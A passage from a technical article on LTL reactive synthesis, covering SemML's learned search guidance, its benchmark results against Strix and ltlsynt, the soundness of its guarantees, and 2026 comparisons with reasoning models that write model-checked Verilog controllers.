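SemML needs hundreds of recommendations per second to be competitive, and computing them takes time away from building the automaton. Pairwise ranking is slow at vertices with many edges, since 16 edges make 120 pairs and 1,024 edges make more than half a million. When a vertex has more than 16 edges, SemML therefore compares each edge with only a few others and then compares every pair among the best eight.

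The models also had to be small. The group tried several kinds and chose gradient-boosted trees, in which each small decision tree corrects the errors of the ones before it. Four models cover different types of vertex, and each has 15 trees of depth 2, so comparing two edges takes at most 30 yes-or-no tests. The group started from more than 150,000 possible features, but the final models use only three to ten each. One model uses only the priority of the edge, how easy the formula is to satisfy and how much control the player has over it. Křetínský and colleagues suspect that this model roughly follows good priorities unless they lead to an obviously lost vertex.

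Larger models with more elaborate features picked the better edge of a pair significantly more often, but they were so slow that SemML solved fewer instances with them.

### SemML against Strix

This time the group kept SYNTCOMP out of the training data so they could test the tool on the whole benchmark set. Instead, they trained on 1,000 synthetic formulas assembled from typical building blocks of specifications. Each formula requires the system to behave in one of several ways if the environment behaves in one of several ways. The training formulas had automata with at most 500 states. A second test set of 200 formulas came from the same generator, but their automata had more than 20,000 states.

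With 30 minutes per instance, SemML solved 1,000 of the 1,111 instances in SYNTCOMP 2024, and Strix solved 978. SemML alone solved 49, and Strix alone solved 27. The lead of 22 understates the difference between the tools, because most of the benchmarks are easy (both tools solved 815 of them in under ten seconds) and many of the rest are too hard for either tool. Many of the instances that only Strix solved were variants of ltl2dba, a relative of the ltl2dpa family on which the semantic rewards had failed in 2019. Křetínský and colleagues suspect that SemML explored these games in the wrong direction and never managed to solve them.

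Which tool is faster depends on the instances compared. SemML took about eleven times as long as Strix on average over all 951 instances that both solved, mainly because SemML needs about a second to start and Strix solves about 600 of them almost instantly. SemML was 2.08 times faster on instances where at least one tool needed more than 30 seconds, and 3.58 times faster on the 30 instances where one needed more than five minutes. SemML solved 83 of the 200 synthetic formulas, including all 30 that Strix solved.

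A preliminary version of SemML won the LTL realizability track of SYNTCOMP in 2024. It did not enter the synthesis track, where tools have to output the controller. SemML does construct a winning strategy internally, but the group had not yet implemented the techniques needed to turn one into a small circuit. Strix no longer took part in the contest by then, but when Křetínský and colleagues later ran both tools on the 1,585 benchmarks of 2025, the preliminary version of SemML decided 1,361 and Strix 1,346.

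### What the learned model adds

Křetínský and colleagues also tested a version of SemML that replaces the learned model with Strix's score and keeps everything else. The appendix gives the results in a form from which one can work out the totals:

| Instances solved | Strix | SemML without the learned model | SemML |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTCOMP 2024, realizable | 550 | 560 | 562 |
| SYNTCOMP 2024, unrealizable | 428 | 439 | 438 |
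| SYNTCOMP 2024, total | 978 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Synthetic | 30 | 67 | 83 |

SemML's lead on SYNTCOMP falls only from 22 instances to 21 without the learned model, so the new exploration loop and the engineering account for almost all of it. Most of the speed-up remains too. On the hardest instances that both tools solved, SemML without learning was 3.26 times faster than Strix. On SYNTCOMP instances that took SemML more than 30 seconds with or without learning, the two versions were equally fast on average. Learning made SemML about 1.2 times faster on the realizable instances in this group and slower on the unrealizable ones.

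The abstract of the 2025 paper describes the results as the first demonstration that approaches aided by machine learning can outperform the best existing tools in real LTL synthesis. This is true of the tool as a whole, which uses machine learning and outperformed Strix, but the experiment provides almost no evidence that the learning contributed to its performance on the real benchmarks.

The labels may still be useful. Strix's score is itself a form of trueness, and both versions of SemML use trueness to decide where to backtrack, so the test measures what a trained model adds to a simple semantic score. The group did not test a version of SemML that explores without the labels, which would be needed to measure what they contribute.

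The models learned to choose better edges, at least in synthetic games. In games of this kind that they were not trained on, their choices were worth 75 to 93 percent of the best available edge, depending on the type of vertex, compared with 59 to 75 percent for Strix's score and about 50 percent for random choice. These better choices helped on the large synthetic formulas, where SemML solved 67 instances without the model and a net 16 more with it.

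Křetínský and colleagues give two main reasons why so little of this carried over to SYNTCOMP. The first is that the models had not been trained on similar formulas. The gain on the synthetic set fits this explanation, although the two sets also differ in other ways. The second is the mix of benchmarks. Many realizable families are arbiters, for which any tool has to explore nearly the whole game, so guidance only adds time. Many unrealizable families are arbiters with a fault hidden at an adjustable depth, and a model that happens to suit one such family can shift the total. On unrealizable specifications, for example, the learned model gained seven instances, mostly from one family of faulty arbiters, and lost eight, mostly from another.

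The first explanation is easy to test by training on SYNTCOMP formulas as well. Křetínský and colleagues planned such a version for industrial users but thought evaluating it on the same benchmarks would be unfair.

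## What the guarantee covers, and the 2026 challenge from reasoning models

SemML's learned model often recommends the wrong edge, but this can never make SemML return a wrong answer, because the model only guides the search and exact computation determines the result. Křetínský argued for this division of labour well before SemML existed. In *Learning Small Strategies Fast*, a talk at the Alan Turing Institute, Křetínský (2018) described formal methods as precise but prone to running out of memory, and learning as scalable but weak on guarantees. In his 2024 talk, he summarised the combination as "precise computation" and "focus on important stuff".

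Křetínský closed his 2018 talk by asking how much rigour researchers should give up. In his view, using a learned model as an oracle "seems fine" and several techniques required no compromise. But he asked whether producing arbitrary controllers would still be verification.

### Rigorous bounds from simulated runs

*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014), by Brázdil, Chatterjee, Křetínský and others, presents one of the techniques without compromise. In a Markov decision process, a controller picks an action in each state, and fixed probabilities then determine the next state. The task is to find the highest probability of reaching a goal that any controller can achieve. Ordinary methods often fail because they keep the whole model in memory.

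The 2014 algorithm stores a lower bound L and an upper bound U on the success probability of each action, starting from 0 and 1. It simulates a run from the starting state, always taking an action with the highest upper bound, until the run reaches the goal or a dead end. It then works backwards along the run and updates both bounds for each action a taken in a state s:

U(s, a) ← Σ Δ(s, a, s′) · U(s′)

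L(s, a) ← Σ Δ(s, a, s′) · L(s′)

Here Δ(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′, and U(s′) and L(s′) are the highest upper and lower bounds among the actions available in s′. The algorithm stops when the two bounds at the starting state differ by less than a chosen precision.

Always taking the action with the highest upper bound is a form of optimism. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that a promising action either turns out to be as good as it seemed, which raises its lower bound, or turns out to be worse, which reduces its upper bound.

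Suppose action a reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise fails, while action b fails with probability 0.8 and otherwise enters a region of a million states. After trying each action once, the algorithm has calculated that a succeeds with probability 0.9 and b with probability at most 0.2, even if every state in the region leads to the goal. It can stop after simulating at most one run through that region.

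The simulation determines which bounds the algorithm updates, but every update keeps the true value between the lower and upper bounds, so an unlucky simulation only slows the algorithm down. If two states lead to each other, each can keep the other's upper bound at 1 forever. Brázdil and colleagues solved this by detecting such loops during the exploration.

They also gave an algorithm for systems whose probabilities are unknown and which a program can only sample. The probability that its bounds are wrong is below a limit the user sets. In his 2018 talk, Křetínský left open the question of when this weaker guarantee is enough.

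### Why bad advice cannot produce a wrong controller

For parity games, strategy improvement corrects any wrong choices in its starting strategy. SemML also has to analyze a partly built game and, like Strix, counts everything unexplored as lost for the player whose win it is checking.

Suppose the system has a winning strategy in the explored part under this rule. The strategy never lets the token leave that part, because leaving would count as a loss, and it wins against every reply the environment can make there. The same runs occur with the same priorities in the whole game, so the strategy also wins the whole game. The argument for the environment is the same with the players swapped.

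In the request game from the first section, a guide that always recommends "grant" leads SemML to build only Idle and the two system vertices behind it. The system wins this part, so SemML never needs to construct Waiting. A guide that always recommends "no grant" leads to a part in which the system loses. When SemML tests whether the environment wins, however, it counts the unexplored "grant" edges as lost for the environment, so it does not conclude that the specification is unrealizable. Since neither player has been shown to win, SemML adds more edges and eventually finds the "grant" edges.

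### What the guarantee leaves out

The proof shows only that the controller satisfies the specification. A controller that grants at every step satisfies G(r ⇒ F g), even if the designer wanted grants only after requests and forgot to specify that. Křetínský and colleagues conceded in 2023 that writing a complete specification is not trivial. The guarantee also assumes that the translation, the solver and the program that outputs the controller contain no bugs. The 2026 version of SemML therefore includes a model checker for the controllers it produces.

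The guarantee also doesn't ensure an answer in a practical amount of time. When Křetínský and colleagues ran four tools on 1,585 SYNTCOMP benchmarks in 2026, allowing 30 minutes for each, 128 benchmarks remained unsolved.

A guessed strategy has no guarantee unless it is checked. In 2023, Křetínský and colleagues suggested using unchecked strategies as a best effort for games too large for any rigorous method. Such a strategy needs no preparation, since a program can evaluate the current state's label and pick an edge as it runs. But the learned guess lost 15 percent of the SYNTCOMP games in their test, and those were all small enough to check. The failure rate could be much higher on larger games that can't be checked.

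### Writing the whole controller

A rival line of research relies more on learning by having a model write the entire controller. A model checker then either proves the controller correct or returns a counterexample, a run that violates the specification. This approach exploits the fact that checking a controller against an LTL formula takes only polynomial memory, whereas synthesis can take doubly exponential time.

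Frederik Schmitt, Christopher Hahn and colleagues introduced neural circuit synthesis in 2021 by training a Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to translate LTL specifications directly into circuits. Later work added a second network that repairs rejected circuits. Křetínský and colleagues objected that this is not a complete procedure, because the repairs may never end.

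Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2024) restored completeness in *NeuroSynt* by running a conventional solver alongside the network and accepting whichever answer came first. They trained a network of about 15 million parameters on 600,000 specifications. On its own, the network solved 35 percent of the 1,075 benchmarks from SYNTCOMP 2022, up from 22 percent for the 2021 model. It solved 31 instances that Strix did not, and 20 that no conventional tool had solved. At least 18 of those 20 were arbiters with an impossible extra requirement. The training specifications recombined fragments of the same SYNTCOMP benchmarks, so the test was not independent of the training data.

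When Křetínský and colleagues tried to compare SemML with NeuroSynt in 2025, they could not get NeuroSynt to run on their machine. They instead combined the results that NeuroSynt's developers supplied for its network with their own results for Strix. This combination solved 1,001 SYNTCOMP instances, and SemML solved 1,000. The network alone solved 349. It added 23 instances to those Strix solved, 19 of them from a single family of faulty arbiters, and it solved only eight that SemML did not.

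### Reasoning models

General-purpose language models at first looked much weaker. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compared them with symbolic tools on several kinds of synthesis, and GPT-5 solved 229 of the LTL benchmarks. However, GPT-5 had to produce circuits gate by gate, without feedback from counterexamples, and only for realizable specifications.

Two months later, in *Natural Synthesis* (2026), Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They gave reasoning models the specification in the compact format used by SYNTCOMP and asked for a module in Verilog, a hardware description language. They removed comments and names that might hint at the solution. If the specification is unrealizable, the model has to write the environment instead, with inputs and outputs swapped, and the model checker tests whether this module makes every system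 violate the specification. If the model checker rejects a module, the reasoning model gets it back with the counterexample.

The table shows how many of the 1,586 instances from SYNTCOMP 2025 each model solved:

| Model | No feedback | One round of feedback | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,449 | 1,467 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,311 | 1,355 |

The competition's winner, ltlsynt, solved 1,297. It is a conventional tool that builds the whole automaton. SemML came second with 1,295.

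In one respect, this comparison is unfair to the language models. The competition evaluates controllers only for realizable specifications, but the models also had to provide a correct environment for each unrealizable one. Unrealizable specifications accounted for 752 of GPT-5.5's first 1,392 solutions. The totals are also lower bounds, because the model checker, limited to ten minutes and 32 GB of memory, ran out of time on a significant share of the modules.

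Most of the models' ability depends on extended reasoning. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved 123 instances. At its highest setting, it averaged about 6,900 reasoning tokens per instance, or 11 million for one pass through the benchmarks. One call on a hard instance took about four minutes. Three such calls, with their checks, would probably fit within the competition's one-hour limit, but the calls run on a provider's hardware rather than the competition's machines.

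The success rate may be lower on new specifications. The benchmarks are public, so the models may have seen them in training and recognized some even with the names removed. Every accepted controller is still correct, because the model checker verifies each one.

Yet there is also a good reason for the models to do well. One benchmark requires a detector that signals when all of 27 clients have finished. GPT-5.5 or Gemini can describe this in under 20 lines of Verilog, with one bit of memory for each client. A machine with a separate state for every combination of those bits would have about 134 million states. Many SYNTCOMP families have a similarly regular structure, and larger parameters hardly lengthen the Verilog. Of 57 such specifications, each in its hardest version, GPT-5.5 solved 41 on average, while ltlsynt and SemML solved 19 each.

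Schmitt and colleagues also asked for designs that work for any number of clients. No algorithm can check such designs in general, so they checked each one for specific numbers of clients, up to the largest in SYNTCOMP. About 35 of the 57 passed, but the checks don't prove that these designs work for more clients.

When the starting point was a description in ordinary English, the guarantee depended on who wrote the formal specification. In one experiment, Gemini translated each description into a formal specification and then wrote a circuit for it. On average, 33.7 of 57 circuits provably satisfied Gemini's own specification, but only 25.7 also provably satisfied the one written by people. The other eight or so were proven correct only against Gemini's specification, which may not have stated the right requirement.

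### SemML 2.0

Schmitt and colleagues used SemML's 2025 competition result, which probably understates the tool's performance. According to Křetínský and colleagues, new benchmarks that year triggered a crash that was trivial to fix. The result also predates SemML 2.0, which the group presented in April 2026, a month before *Natural Synthesis*.

The new version can output a winning strategy as a circuit or as a Mealy machine, which lists the output and next state for every state and input. It does this for both players, so it can also show why a specification is unrealizable.

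To keep these machines small, SemML 2.0 merges states before choosing their outputs. The game solver often finds several correct outputs for a state, and states can merge if they share a correct output and lead to states that can also merge. An existing program, MeMin, finds such merges, but it relies on a group of states having a common output whenever every pair does. That isn't true of three states that allow the outputs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, for example. The group added constraints to handle such cases.

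SemML 2.0 also uses the semantic labels to choose the bits in which a circuit stores its current state. A good choice can make the circuit much smaller. The tool extends a method from Strix that assigns one bit to each sub-formula that may occur in a label, then removes the bits it does not need to tell the states apart.

The group also changed the learned guidance. Before scoring an edge, SemML 2.0 discards goals that the opponent controls, on the assumption that the opponent will resolve them in the worst way. To save time at vertices with many edges, it now scores each edge separately and compares only the top eight in pairs. Another small model predicts which player's search should go first.

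The group gave each tool 30 minutes per benchmark:

| Instances solved, of 1,585 | Realizability | Mealy machine | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| SemML, first version | 1,361 | not supported | 1,273 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

SemML 2.0's circuits were about as small as those of Strix, and its Mealy machines were significantly smaller than those of either competing tool. A fast mode that skips the slowest reductions produced 1,392 circuits, but they were larger.

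These results do not show how much the learning contributes. Křetínský and colleagues attribute the 51 additional realizability results to both better guidance and better engineering, and they did not test the new version with learning switched off. Some of the gain certainly came from other changes, such as a better ordering of variables in the decision diagrams, which was a key factor in solving one entire family of benchmarks.

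### Solver or reasoning model?

Against SemML 2.0, GPT-5.5's lead after two rounds of feedback shrinks from 172 instances to 92 for circuits, or 75 in fast mode. These differences are rough because they combine two experiments with different time limits, hardware and rules for unrealizable specifications. Both language models date from early 2026, so newer ones may well do better.

Both approaches are sound, provided that the model checker accepts the proposed controller. Only SemML is complete. A language model's failure does not show whether a controller exists, and the competition's records do not establish this for 709 of the 1,586 specifications. Given enough time and memory, SemML would settle all of them. After 30 minutes, however, SemML 2.0 left 173 instances undecided, more than the 119 that GPT-5.5 left unsolved. GPT-5.5 might solve more with further attempts, though it gained 57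 instances from the first round of feedback and only 18 from the second.

SemML fails on some specifications that have obvious solutions. In one family, each output only has to copy an input. ltlsynt solves these in under a second by briefly inspecting the formula, while SemML 2.0 runs out of time exploring an enormous game. A model that writes the controller directly can also work from the formula without exploring the game.

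The two approaches could also work together, as in NeuroSynt. Křetínský and colleagues see great potential in such portfolios, because SemML 2.0 and Strix each produce much smaller circuits than the other on some benchmarks. A portfolio of SemML 2.0 and a reasoning model would be complete because of SemML, and it would follow Křetínský's 2018 rule as long as a model checker verified every controller the reasoning model wrote.
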